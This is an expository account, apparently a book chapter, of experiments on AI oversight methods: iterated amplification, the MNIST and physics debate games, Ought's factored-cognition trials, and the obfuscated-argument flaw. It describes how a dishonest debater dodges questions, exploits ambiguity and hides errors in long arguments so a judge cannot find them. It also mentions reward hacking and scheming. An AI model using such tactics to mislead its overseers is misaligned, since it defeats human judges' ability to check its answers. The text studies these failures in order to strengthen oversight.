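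X's replies are random at first, but the program can work out two or three shuffles from look-ups alone. Once X has learned those answers, the program can use them to work out four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. Splitting 63 shuffles into single shuffles would take 63 look-ups, as many as doing them one at a time, so the method is only useful if X learns to give the answer in one step.

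To find the first point on a path, the program for shortest paths gives X the same question it is trying to answer. It then gets a second candidate, either by querying X again or by picking a random neighbor of the starting point. If both candidates are next to the starting point, it uses X's distance estimates to keep the one closer to the destination. This hardly splits the question, but it makes the team's answer a little better than X's own, which is all that amplification needs in each round.

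### Whether the loop holds together

A model that learns from a team containing copies of itself could easily compound its own mistakes. If X is mistaken about 15 shuffles, the team may be mistaken about 31, and X then learns that mistake too. Christiano and colleagues saw small losses of accuracy of this kind. X was always less accurate than the team it imitated, and the team was slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level down, because the team needed several correct replies to get one answer right.

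The losses stayed small enough for X to learn all five puzzles. The researchers had taken precautions. The copies of X in the team used an average of recent versions of the model. Early trials suggested that this made training steadier. The puzzles started at size 8 and grew towards 64 only when X could predict at least 85 percent of the team's answers. The program could also return a question mark when X's replies contradicted each other.

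For comparison, the researchers trained models directly on the true answers. Amplification came close to these models' results, with "at worst a modest slowdown". OpenAI said the aim was to match ordinary training while using less information, not to beat it.

Direct training needed tens of millions of labeled examples. Amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program, because a second model soon learned to imitate how the program split questions. If each call or label took a person one minute, 24,000 calls would take 400 hours, and ten million labels would take 19 years without a break. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more examples of splitting, though still fewer than the number of labeled examples direct training would need.

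Amplification used about twice as much computation per question. Each answer from the team took between three and ten calls to X and as many to the model imitating the program. Since X trained on each answer about ten times, producing the answers took roughly as much computation as learning from them. This result is encouraging for competitiveness only if the factor stays near two on tasks that are harder to split.

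### What the simplifications removed

Christiano and colleagues list four simplifications in their experiments. Because a program replaces the person, the experiments don't test how the method works with a human overseer at its root. They also don't test whether tasks can be broken into easier parts, since the researchers chose puzzles they had already written down how to split. The questions are about shuffles and involve no value judgments.

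They also chose puzzles that ordinary algorithms can solve. This let them measure X's accuracy, but it removed the capability gap, since no puzzle was beyond the people running the experiment.

X learned by copying the team's answers, but the researchers expected that many important uses would instead train X to maximize a reward based on the team's judgments. The experiment gave X no reward to exploit, so we can infer little from its stability about how well amplification would work when reward hacking is possible.

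The last simplification is that the researchers chose training questions that already covered the subquestions. For a real task, the designers would have to work out in advance which subquestions a person might ask.

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, point out two more limitations. The experiment used a separate model for each puzzle, and each puzzle broke down into smaller puzzles of the same kind, whereas a transit plan breaks down into quite different questions about passengers, building costs and interest rates. As of July 2019, they knew of no other paper that had implemented amplification, and of no published work applying it to tasks in ordinary language.

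Amplification can fail even when the splitting is perfect. A small neural network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one step, even from correct examples, so it can't learn this from a team either. The five successes therefore depended partly on choosing puzzles whose answers X could learn.

The program also never made a mistake, unlike any human overseer. A later project adapted the code to add overseer errors, but it ended after early runs with a tiny model on easy tasks. In those runs, X became more reliable than the team teaching it. This is plausible if the errors were random, because a model that imitates many answers can average out occasional slips, though not a mistake that the overseer makes every time. Irving and colleagues likewise note that supervised learning can remove unsystematic errors from its training data.

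### A debate about handwritten digits

The debate experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits in white on black. Two debaters see an image that is hidden from the judge. Each debater claims that the image shows a particular digit, and they take turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time until the judge has seen four or six. The judge then picks whichever of the two digits it scores higher.

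In an example from Irving and colleagues, the image shows a 5 and Alice has to convince the judge that it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which both digits share. Bob reveals pixels at the top right, where most 6s have nothing, and the judge chooses 5.

The judge was a small neural network that the researchers trained to recognize digits from randomly chosen pixels and then kept fixed during the debates. On its own, it was right 59.4 percent of the time with six random pixels and 48.2 percent with four.

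The researchers used a search program to choose the debaters' moves instead of training the debaters. Before each move, the program ran 10,000 trial continuations and used the judge to score them. Irving and colleagues say this models the limit in which debaters make no generalization errors. The experiment starts close to best play, so it doesn't test whether debaters could learn to reach the equilibrium through training. The search also let both sides rehearse against an exact copy of their judge, which nobody could do with a human judge.

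In the main version, the liar had to commit to a wrong digit before the first move. The experiment tried all nine possible lies for each image, and the liar won if any of them worked. This was harder for the honest debater than facing a single lie, where a judge guessing between the two digits would be right half the time. In a second version, the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge ended up favoring any wrong one.

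| Pixels shown | Who moves first | Honest wins, no commitment | Honest wins, liar commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the debaters had to commit to a digit at the start, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. Without that commitment, about half or more of the gain disappeared. A liar that can change its answer can wait to see which pixels the honest debater reveals, then steer the judge towards whichever wrong digit still fits. Irving and colleagues think this illustrates why debates can be short in theory, because a claim stated at the start leaves fewer arguments to answer.

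Some lies, such as calling a 5 an 8 or a 4 a 9, worked much better than others. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. The best evidence that a digit is not an 8 may be a black spot where an 8 would have a white line, but the honest debater was not allowed to reveal it.

### Knowing more instead of thinking better

The MNIST game replaced the capability gap with an information gap by showing the debaters an image that was hidden from the judge. In the announcement by Irving and colleagues, the full image stands for information beyond human scale, and each pixel for a point made in ordinary language.

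The substitution does test part of the proposal. Some questions involve more material than a person could examine, such as an enormous photograph of the sky or the whole internet, and the proposal lets debaters show the judge small pieces of it. The judge of such a debate lacks information, and the MNIST game reproduces that problem on a small scale.

The MNIST debate experiment leaves out questions on which the judge has all the information but can't understand it. The debaters saw the whole image and could plan ahead, but they relied on the judge's own scores to tell which pixels looked like which digit, so they were no better than the judge at recognizing digits.

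The game's rules also gave truth part of its advantage, because a debater could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about what was in them. Irving and colleagues say that some protection of this kind is necessary when debaters reveal parts of a question, since debating a coin flip is useless if the coin stays hidden. But most arguments in ordinary language contain claims that the judge can't look up. Leike and colleagues called the results promising but asked whether truth would keep its advantage when statements are not easy to fact-check.

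### Why one debater had to lie

Irving and colleagues thought assigning sides would be especially useful with human debaters, who might otherwise tell the truth because they prefer to. If both debaters were honest and agreed, the debate would not test whether a lie can win.

"AI safety via debate" predicts that debaters free to choose their answers will become honest if honesty beats every lie, but this reasoning covers only the images on which honesty won. When the debaters revealed six pixels and the liar had to commit to its answer in advance, the liar won 11.1 percent of the time. If the judge can be persuaded that a certain 4 is a 9, a debater with a free choice should say 9. Its opponent may do the same, and they would then agree on the wrong digit.

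Assigning sides also requires someone to know the right answer beforehand. This works for measuring whether honest debaters win, but not for training on questions that nobody can answer. The 88.9 percent therefore measures how often a debater who was given the truth could defend it, not how accurately a system could find the truth through debate.

### Questions on which the same game fails

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the MNIST game into a mathematical model. In their "feature debates", a world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and every argument truthfully reveals the value of one feature. The judge knows how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on what the debaters reveal. Each debater gets N turns.

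The best strategies provably lead to the truth if the answer depends on at most N features, because the honest debater can reveal all of them alone. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the result can be as wrong as possible.

- **One side may have much more to prove.** Suppose the question is whether ten switches are all on, and each is equally likely to be on or off. If they are all on and the honest debater has six turns, the judge sees six switches that are on and still puts the chance of all ten at 1 in 16. The liar only has to talk about something else.
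- **The answer may turn on the last fact.** If the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, the judge stays at 50 percent until someone reveals the final one. If the judge expects most switches to be off, each new one that is on can swing the verdict to the other side.
- **A liar can stall.** The liar reveals an unlikely problem with the honest answer, and the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing an equally unlikely fact that fixes it. In some versions, a single misleading argument takes several turns to explain away.

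These questions are artificial, but people also run out of patience and find some positions harder to defend. The honest debater has a much easier task with a handwritten digit. The digit covers far more than six pixels, so the theorem guarantees nothing, but neighboring pixels carry much of the same information and a few well-chosen ones can be enough to identify it. The MNIST result shows that the game can reward honesty, at least when the evidence is this redundant.

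Kovařík and Carey also suggest that if the outcome changes a lot when the debaters swap places, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. In the MNIST results, this warning would apply when the liar makes no commitment, because moving second then helped the honest debater by 17 percentage points with four pixels and 14 with six. With commitment, the difference was about three points.

The toy judges were in one respect easier to fool than a person might be. Kovařík and Carey's judge does not account for debaters choosing evidence strategically, and the MNIST classifier was trained on randomly chosen pixels. A person who knows that one side is lying can consider why a debater showed a particular pixel.

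### Cat or dog

Kovařík and Carey considered it critical that debaters can make broad claims that later evidence can contradict. The MNIST game had only one such claim, the digit itself. Irving and colleagues built a website for an informal game between people that allows many more such claims. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which is hidden from the judge, and argue over which animal it shows. They can say anything to the judge and draw rectangles to point at parts of the image, but each can reveal only one pixel.

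In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice honestly says a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob says it is a blade of grass behind a dog. Alice replies that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob now has to explain why it doesn't. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. The one-pixel limit matters less than it seems to, because a player can immediately expose a false claim about a color, and letting the claim pass more or less concedes it.

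Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult and said that the honest player usually won, but they left formal experiments for later. Shah (2018) reports in *The Alignment Newsletter #6* that Vaniver became more optimistic about debate after playing several games on the website, but worried that it worked because the examples were toys.

People find it hard to invent a detailed and consistent lie on the spot, so the OpenAI players usually made the game fairer to the liar by limiting how quickly the judge could ask questions. A more capable AI system might not need the extra time.

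## Amplification tested with people, and what became of it

OpenAI's experiments with puzzles showed that a model can learn from a team when a program splits up the puzzles, but they didn't test whether people can split up questions that anybody cares about. Ought, a non-profit research group, studied this, mostly without using AI. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded Ought to find ways for machine learning to support careful thinking, and the foundation Open Philanthropy funded its work on deliberation and amplification.

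Ought had a good reason to start with people. If a person and several assistants can't solve a problem by splitting it up, the model X that imitates the team has nothing good to learn, however well it learns. Researchers can also test the team before capable AI assistants exist, by having other people play the assistants. Such an experiment keeps the human root in full but drops training, so it mainly tests decomposability.

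### A tree of people

In a 2018 progress update, Ought asked whether people could answer difficult questions by dividing the thinking among workers "who don't know the big picture", an approach it called factored cognition. A worker helping with a physics problem might not know that it's about physics.

Stuhlmüller's plan gave each person a workspace containing one question. The person could answer it, take notes, or ask subquestions. Each subquestion opened a new workspace for somebody else, who could not see the first one and could ask subquestions in turn. The questions formed a tree whose branches shared a limited amount of time. If a question was about a whole book, the workspace held a pointer to the book, and the person could open the parts they needed.

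The isolation was deliberate, because someone who spends a week on a problem builds up an understanding that they could never fully write down, and a model couldn't learn it from the record. If nobody works for more than 15 minutes, everything the group knows has to appear in a question, a note or an answer. Stuhlmüller expected this to be hardest for problems that people normally solve by learning over time, such as an exercise halfway through a math textbook, which readers can do only because they have worked through the earlier chapters.

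The question-and-answer format doesn't rule out any computation. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, used it to evaluate two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. Ought reported around the end of 2018 that his software had recorded the steps and could then evaluate every other expression without human help. So when people fail at a problem in this format, either they haven't found a way to split it or they have run out of time.

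Ought was slow to test this. By the time of the earlier update, it had run only informal trials with one user at a time, and it admitted that it should already have run some with several. A single user who splits a question and then answers the pieces remembers the whole question, so Ought could learn little about isolation from those trials.

Ought ran the first real sessions online in late 2018. Each of the seven sessions lasted an hour and had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In all but one session, the participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. They usually had 90 seconds per workspace.

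A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way. Sessions lasted an hour, so the groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted. The 90-second limit also made the work frantic, and Ought became more optimistic about limiting the text passing in and out of a workspace, for instance to 400 characters. To save time, it introduced "oracles", participants who knew the full background and directly answered any subquestion that people could obviously have split further. This let the others concentrate on the doubtful parts, but Ought had to assume that the skipped branches would have worked.

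Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It expected the participants to solve these SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but suspected that the sessions hadn't yet reached the hard part of the problem.

Ought also tested part of the learning half of amplification, in a separate project with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They asked people to judge how likely statements were to be true, first quickly and then with more time to think, and trained models to predict the slow judgments mostly from fast ones. Two of the researchers made the same predictions by hand and did about as well as a simple model, which suggests that the data contained few patterns to learn. Stuhlmüller alone spent about 400 hours on the project, and Ought conceded that it had gained little for the effort.

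### Ten minutes each

Ben Goldhaber ran a second series of experiments for Ought, without the tree. Participants took turns at programming problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that need both an insight and working code. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each person had ten minutes before passing their notes and code to the next. Everyone could see the whole problem, but on a hard one it could take all ten minutes to read what the others had done. This would work only if people left small, self-contained jobs for the next person.

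The relays solved four of the 40 problems, but this was not clearly a failure, given how little time many of the problems got. Ought counted 281 turns, or about 47 hours, an average of 70 minutes per problem. A participant working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. Fifteen of the problems got fewer than five turns, so many relays stopped before even a lone programmer could have been expected to finish.

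The longest relay ran through 41 people and nearly seven hours, and it failed at least partly because of one wrong line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes. In another relay, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by about one part in a hundred million, which Project Euler still counts as wrong. One participant remembered opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step. They made the most progress when a predecessor had left a well-defined job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that they could do without understanding the rest.

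Some of the trouble came from using a crowd of strangers. Their skill varied widely, and some could not have solved the problems alone either. They also could not tell whether the code they inherited was good. Copies of one model would at least be equally skilled, though they could still pass on a bug. Goldhaber later wrote that the relay had not been particularly informative about factored cognition, because the problems, the teams or the software could each have caused the trouble.

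### From doing the work to judging it

In 2019, Ought stopped asking groups to produce answers and had them judge experts' answers instead. Stuhlmüller called this the biggest recent change to the experiments, and defended keeping them small while the design was still changing from week to week. He compared the old design to amplification in which the model being trained imitates the team, and the new one to amplification in which the model is trained by reinforcement learning, with the team's judgments as the reward.

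By October, a judge in the experiment had to say what a critic thought of a music album but could read only 650 characters, far fewer than the review contained. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong one. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question started a new round in which a different judge had to decide which of the two replies was honest. Experts could lie about anything except the text and position of quotations. More than 60 participants were together spending over 150 hours a week on the experiment.

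This is close to debate, except that one side has to lie, as in OpenAI's game with handwritten digits. The judges also no longer have to find the right way to split up a task, because the experts, who know the whole text, do much of that for them.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought (2020) published results from a simpler version in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The same expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using a few subclaims and quotations supporting each one. A second expert chose quotations that might undermine each step.

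Each judge saw one step of an argument and never saw the review. Some judges read the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely it was to be true if all the subclaims were. Others read one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. An argument passed only if every step passed, so judges could reject a false claim by spotting one bad step.

At least four people judged each step, and the researchers combined their estimates using a rule with two settings: which estimate counted (the lowest, say, or the middle one) and how high it had to be. They analyzed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. They compared the full arguments with a shallower version that had quotations but no subclaims, and with the claim alone. For each version, they picked the settings that accepted the most true claims, provided that more than 80 percent of the accepted claims were true.

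| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | Claim, subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

So people who each saw a fragment could sometimes tell a good argument from a bad one. But the researchers chose the settings after seeing the data, which inflates the accuracy in all three columns. Judges who saw only the claim were guessing, yet the fitted settings brought their accuracy to 55 percent, compared with the 51 percent that rejecting everything would have achieved. When the researchers used the middle estimate and required it to exceed 75 percent, accuracy on the full arguments was also 55 percent.

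The settings mattered so much because the judges disagreed widely about the same step. They were also credulous, giving most steps an average estimate above 50 percent even when the expert who wrote the claim knew it was false.

Amplification relies on deeper trees doing better than shallow ones, so the most important comparison is between the last two columns. Those columns differ by only a couple of arguments, and Ought said its results didn't show whether the extra level helped. Some judges of the deeper arguments had also seen more text, which should have given those arguments an advantage.

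In one case that the judges got wrong, the expert claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited because of the film's artistic treatment of history, and the judges didn't notice that the subclaims failed to connect the excitement to the politics. The second expert couldn't point this out because rebuttals had to be quotations, and no quotation could show that something was missing. The honest player in the digit game had a similar difficulty because it couldn't reveal black pixels.

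Other evidence was too spread out to quote. Two short quotations about "rich kids" and "slumming brats" made a film's activists sound like high-school students. Anyone who read the full review would learn that they were older, but no passage of 200 characters made this clear. True claims could be hard to support for the same reason. A critic may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and then no single sentence proves much. Irving and colleagues had worried about judgments that rest on many weak pieces of evidence, and such judgments are common in film criticism.

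Ought itself listed further problems. Its own employees, who knew the experiment's purpose, wrote the claims and chose ones that suited arguments of this depth. Many participants judged several steps of the same argument, so they did not judge each step in complete isolation, although Ought excluded judgments when people reported that they had seen too much. Ought proposed letting experts write rebuttals in their own words, simplifying the steps, and building larger trees.

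### What should anyone have expected?

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thought the relay had gone exactly as anyone with experience of a large company would predict. In a deliberately one-sided 2022 essay, he compared idealized amplification to a bureaucracy with endless layers. Defenders say that the copies, unlike bureaucrats, would all be trying to help. Wentworth replied that most bureaucrats are trying to help too, and that organizations struggle despite good intentions because it is hard to coordinate people and define the boundaries between their jobs.

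Wentworth also gave an example with only two people. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows contract law. Wentworth expected an owner who was also a legal expert to write a much better contract than the two of them together, even though people have had centuries and plenty of money to solve the problem of combining their knowledge. He may well be right, but amplification only needs the pair to do better than either would alone, and they surely do. The example is a stronger objection to amplification's competitiveness, because developers will have little reason to settle for the pair if unrestricted training produces the equivalent of the owner who knows the law.

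Wentworth also worried about which messages travel up the tree. A helper far down might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is gripping enough, each person passes it on, whether or not it is true. A tree with an exponential number of helpers will produce many such messages, and even if everyone is honest, the ones that reach the top will be those that people find hardest not to repeat.

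Wei Dai, who was skeptical of amplification for other reasons, thought Wentworth was too confident. He argued that economists' explanations of why organizations waste effort depend heavily on people wanting different things, whereas copies of one person share the same goals and can do a huge amount of checking and coordination for free. Wentworth answered that he had seen many coordination problems at startups of about 20 people where everybody basically wanted the company to succeed. Another participant described housemates who trusted one another but spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating what was safe, until they agreed that each would pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. They had needed the price to share information about risk, even though nobody was cheating.

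Rohin Shah, whose newsletter had reported on the cat-or-dog debates, had also predicted that the relay would struggle, but he remained more hopeful about amplification. Before anyone played, he guessed that one of the harder problems would take more than 50 times as long by relay as it would take him alone, or about 1,500 people working ten minutes each. For an easier problem, he thought it plausible that somebody would ignore the notes and just solve it. A participant told Wentworth that this was roughly what happened.

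Shah was optimistic because of differences between people and copies of a model. A company has to teach its procedures to every employee, whereas a developer could work out an elaborate procedure once and every copy would follow it. Wentworth accepted this point, and said that if so much depended on it, somebody should urgently test such procedures with people. Shah also argued that a hundred rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate a team of 2^100, far larger than any human organization. This impressed Wentworth less because, as far as he could see, bureaucracies get worse as they grow.

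Size is also the main reason for discounting Ought's failures. Defenders of the research said they had never expected a small number of people with a few minutes each to solve hard textbook exercises. They said Ought hadn't either, since it had planned from early on to automate parts of much larger trees. The arithmetic supports them. At 90 seconds per person, the team of 29,524 that X is supposed to match after ten rounds with three subquestions each would need 738 hours of work to answer one question. Ought's seven sessions used about 50 hours altogether, including time spent discussing strategy.

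On this view, Ought was looking for a success that would support a case for safety, and a failure would not have shown that factored cognition was hopeless. This is a fair description of what small experiments can do, but if only huge trees count and nobody can afford a huge tree of people, no experiment with people alone could count against amplification. Amplification is meant to reduce the cost by training a model after each round, which requires models capable enough to learn the work.

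### From experiments to a product

Ought hoped to follow its January 2020 results by building arguments five levels deep and judging claims about whole collections of books. Evans (2020) announced the results on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The post received one comment, from Wei Dai, and nobody replied to it there. Dai asked whether this was the final update. He found the experiments inconclusive, had seen no sign of the promised follow-ups, and wanted to know what had happened and what it implied for this approach to alignment.

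Ought moved on to forecasting tools and then to an AI research assistant called Elicit, without ever announcing that factored cognition had failed. According to Wentworth, Christiano told him in 2019 that he would return to more foundational research if Ought's experiments failed, and Christiano later did so.

Ought had already begun to replace people with language models in 2019. It used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to split questions into parts. For example, a question might ask what role an actress plays in *Finding Nemo* but identify her only by another of her roles. The system looked up each part on Google and combined the results. It correctly answered about 30 percent of the questions in a standard collection.

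Elicit applies the same idea to scientific papers. To find out whether a study was double-blind, for example, it might ask a model whether each paragraph mentions a placebo and then combine the answers. Stuhlmüller, in *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum posts, calls Elicit a bet on splitting tasks into steps that people can understand, rather than training end to end on final results. The hope is that small models with narrow, well-specified jobs are easier to check and have less room to scheme.

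This keeps decomposability but gives up much of the rest of the 2018 method. People still decide which kinds of steps are acceptable, but models carry them out. No model has to learn to imitate the whole team, so no better X joins the team for another round. Ought still used the name for part of this work, demonstrating a way to answer questions "by amplification" with a tool that chains together calls to a language model. The demonstration used the original proposal's amplification step without the training that was supposed to follow it.

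When asked in 2022 whether anyone outside Elicit was still researching factored cognition, Stuhlmüller named a few interested people, including Sam Bowman at New York University. He also pointed to machine learning work that avoided end-to-end training but didn't use the term "factored cognition."

Elicit became an independent company in September 2023. Ought (2023) sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of the staff after a board that included Christiano and Owain Evans approved the move. Elicit announced $9 million in funding and said more than 200,000 researchers used the product every month. Ought kept a stake in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume its activities if Elicit made enough money.

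## Debates between people, the flaw they exposed and the revised proofs

While Ought was testing amplification with people, OpenAI tested debate in the same way. Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate proposal, and the philosopher Amanda Askell had argued for such experiments in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Whether debate works depends on how well people judge arguments, so Irving and Askell proposed having people act as both debaters and the judge. Researchers could then study the judging before suitable AI existed.

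An expert can stand in for a superhuman AI if the judge knows much less about the subject. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give the example of a physicist paid according to how good their answers look to a layperson. This creates the same problem as the garage's customer ratings. If researchers could find rules that reward the physicist for being right, they could try the same rules on an AI. If no rules work on physicists, probably none will work on an AI that knows more physics than anyone.

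### Physics experts and lay judges

In the second half of 2019, the OpenAI team had pairs of debaters argue over physics problems they understood well. One debater was assigned to honestly defend the correct answer and the other to defend a clearly worse one. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and pick an answer. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time.

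The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.)

The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could see in full, but preferred physics because the judge would have to follow unfamiliar and confusing concepts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that hiding information from a judge does not reduce the judge's ability to reason. The physics questions therefore came closer to reproducing the capability gap than the game with handwritten digits had, although the gap was only between a layperson and someone who had studied the problem.

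In the earliest debates, the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to collect many judgments from online workers and compare them with judgments made without a debate. It dropped this plan partly because debates were unreliable even with smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a question. From then on, it ran small trials, looked for ways a dishonest debater could win, and changed the rules to block them. Barnes and colleagues reported no accuracy figures, so we can learn from their experiments which tactics exist but not how often debate works.

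### Dishonest tactics and the rules against them

The simplest tactic was to evade questions. In one debate about the ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the density varied within the iceberg. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, then asked a different question to take control of the conversation. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered.

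The team responded by giving debates an explicit structure. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four claims, using no more than 250 characters in total, and then objected to each other's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round. The team let the dishonest debater choose which one, to make the test harder. The judge decided the whole debate based on the final round, which was supposed to concern a very narrow point.

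Short claims turned out to be easy to misuse. Suppose an iceberg with an air bubble floats in a full tub, and the dishonest debater says that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water once the air escapes, but the tub doesn't necessarily overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the amount displaced doesn't increase. The dishonest debater can wait to see which half of the argument the honest debater attacks, then choose the meaning that protects it. The judge can't just punish vagueness, because an honest debater can't define every term in 250 characters either.

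Cross-examination addressed this problem. When a debater makes a statement, the organizers save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, without the copy knowing which part of the argument is now in dispute. If the copy's answers are consistent, they make one half of the argument false, and the opponent can attack that half. If they are inconsistent, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

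The team could not save a copy of a human debater, as they could with an AI, so when a debater gave an unexpected answer, they returned to the point where the term first appeared and replayed the debate from there. This required good faith, since a losing debater could have gone back forever.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, had listed a series of tactics and countermeasures.

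| What went wrong | Rule added |
|---|---|
| A dishonest debater dodged questions | Debaters state explicit claims, and each new round covers one dispute |
| True claims together suggested something false | Debaters can make it the next topic whether the claims support the answer |
| A dishonest debater chose the meaning of vague words later | Cross-examination of an earlier copy |
| A dishonest debater kept returning to the same question, so the debate never ended | Choosing the next topic costs a debater a small part of their score |
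| Exaggerated certainty beat honest uncertainty | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of for winning |
| An honest debater knew that one of two claims was false but not which | Debaters give the probability of each claim on the assumption that the opponent's earlier ones are true |

After each round, both debaters say whether they will pay a small fee to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses the next topic. If both will, one of them is picked at random to choose it.

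The change to the scoring matters because a debater trained to win as often as possible will learn to exaggerate. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99 percent. The exaggerated figure will look better than the honest one 98 times in 100. Under a standard logarithmic score, the dishonest debater loses about 260 times as much when the claim is false as it gains when the claim is true, compared with the honest debater, so exaggerating lowers its average score.

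These additions made the game quite different from the one in the 2018 proposal. The team was using the experiments to design a better version of debate, which could keep improving only as long as each new tactic had a countermeasure.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes found a tactic she couldn't counter while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was sure that, without friction, they had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Arguing for the wrong answer, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure falls where a fluid speeds up, to suggest that one pipe had higher pressure. When she switched sides, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where the mistake was, even though she had just made the argument herself.

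This is an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes. A fast test can show that such a number is composite, meaning it has smaller factors, without finding them. In 2020, nobody could find the factors of RSA-2048.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 has no smaller factors. She picks some number X and makes two claims:

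1. It has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

Bob has run the fast test and knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he doesn't know which. Alice chose X so that a mistake on either side seemed about equally likely. If Bob challenges one side, she splits that range in two and makes the same pair of claims about the halves.

In the debate about counting primes, Bob could always point to the half that contained the error because he knew the true counts. Here, he would have to factor the number to reliably point to the correct half. Its smaller prime factor is below 2^1024, so about 1,000 correct choices in a row would find it. If he guesses, he will almost certainly follow a branch where everything Alice says is true, and the judge will find no mistake at the end.

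Bob can explain the fast test and give a proof that it works, but Alice can object to his proof just as he objects to hers, by saying that it must contain an error somewhere, though she can't tell where. Any step the judge checks will be correct if it comes from Bob's proof and almost always correct if it comes from Alice's.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, since Bob might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than checking his proof. But a dishonest debater can construct similar arguments without cryptography. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a related statement, A, that neither debater can settle and that has an even chance of being true. Then she claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false (the first if A is false, the second if A is true), but nobody knows which.

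She can split both claims again. After ten levels, her argument rests on 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and a judge who checks one at random will find it correct 99.9 percent of the time. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying.

Honest arguments can be long too, so a judge who distrusts any long argument that the opponent calls flawed might reject honest ones. The researchers laid out less than half of each of two honest physics arguments, and each already had at least 20 steps. An error in almost any step could have invalidated the conclusion, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure to side with the honest debater on the smallest points.

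Bob could also try to persuade the judge that Alice's argument has this deceptive form. He may be right but unable to explain why. For example, an expert who has solved hundreds of physics problems may feel that an approach is needlessly messy without being able to prove it to someone who lacks that experience.

Barnes and Christiano thought the problem might also limit amplification. The overseer could split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and nobody could tell the resulting tree of answers from a good one without checking all of it.

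### What the theory lost

The theorem that debate can decide any problem in PSPACE assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Cross-examination had seemed to extend the result to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Barnes and Christiano, who never expected real debaters to have unlimited power, had hoped that an AI could represent a problem cleverly enough to find the weak point in an enormous argument without going through all of it.

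They concluded that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA (short for Merlin–Arthur). MA is much like NP, in which a polynomial-time judge checks a written proof, except that the judge may use random numbers and occasionally be wrong. If the answer to a problem is "yes", the judge accepts some proof of polynomial length at least two-thirds of the time, and if the answer is "no", the judge rejects every proof at least two-thirds of the time. Repeating the check makes mistakes as rare as needed.

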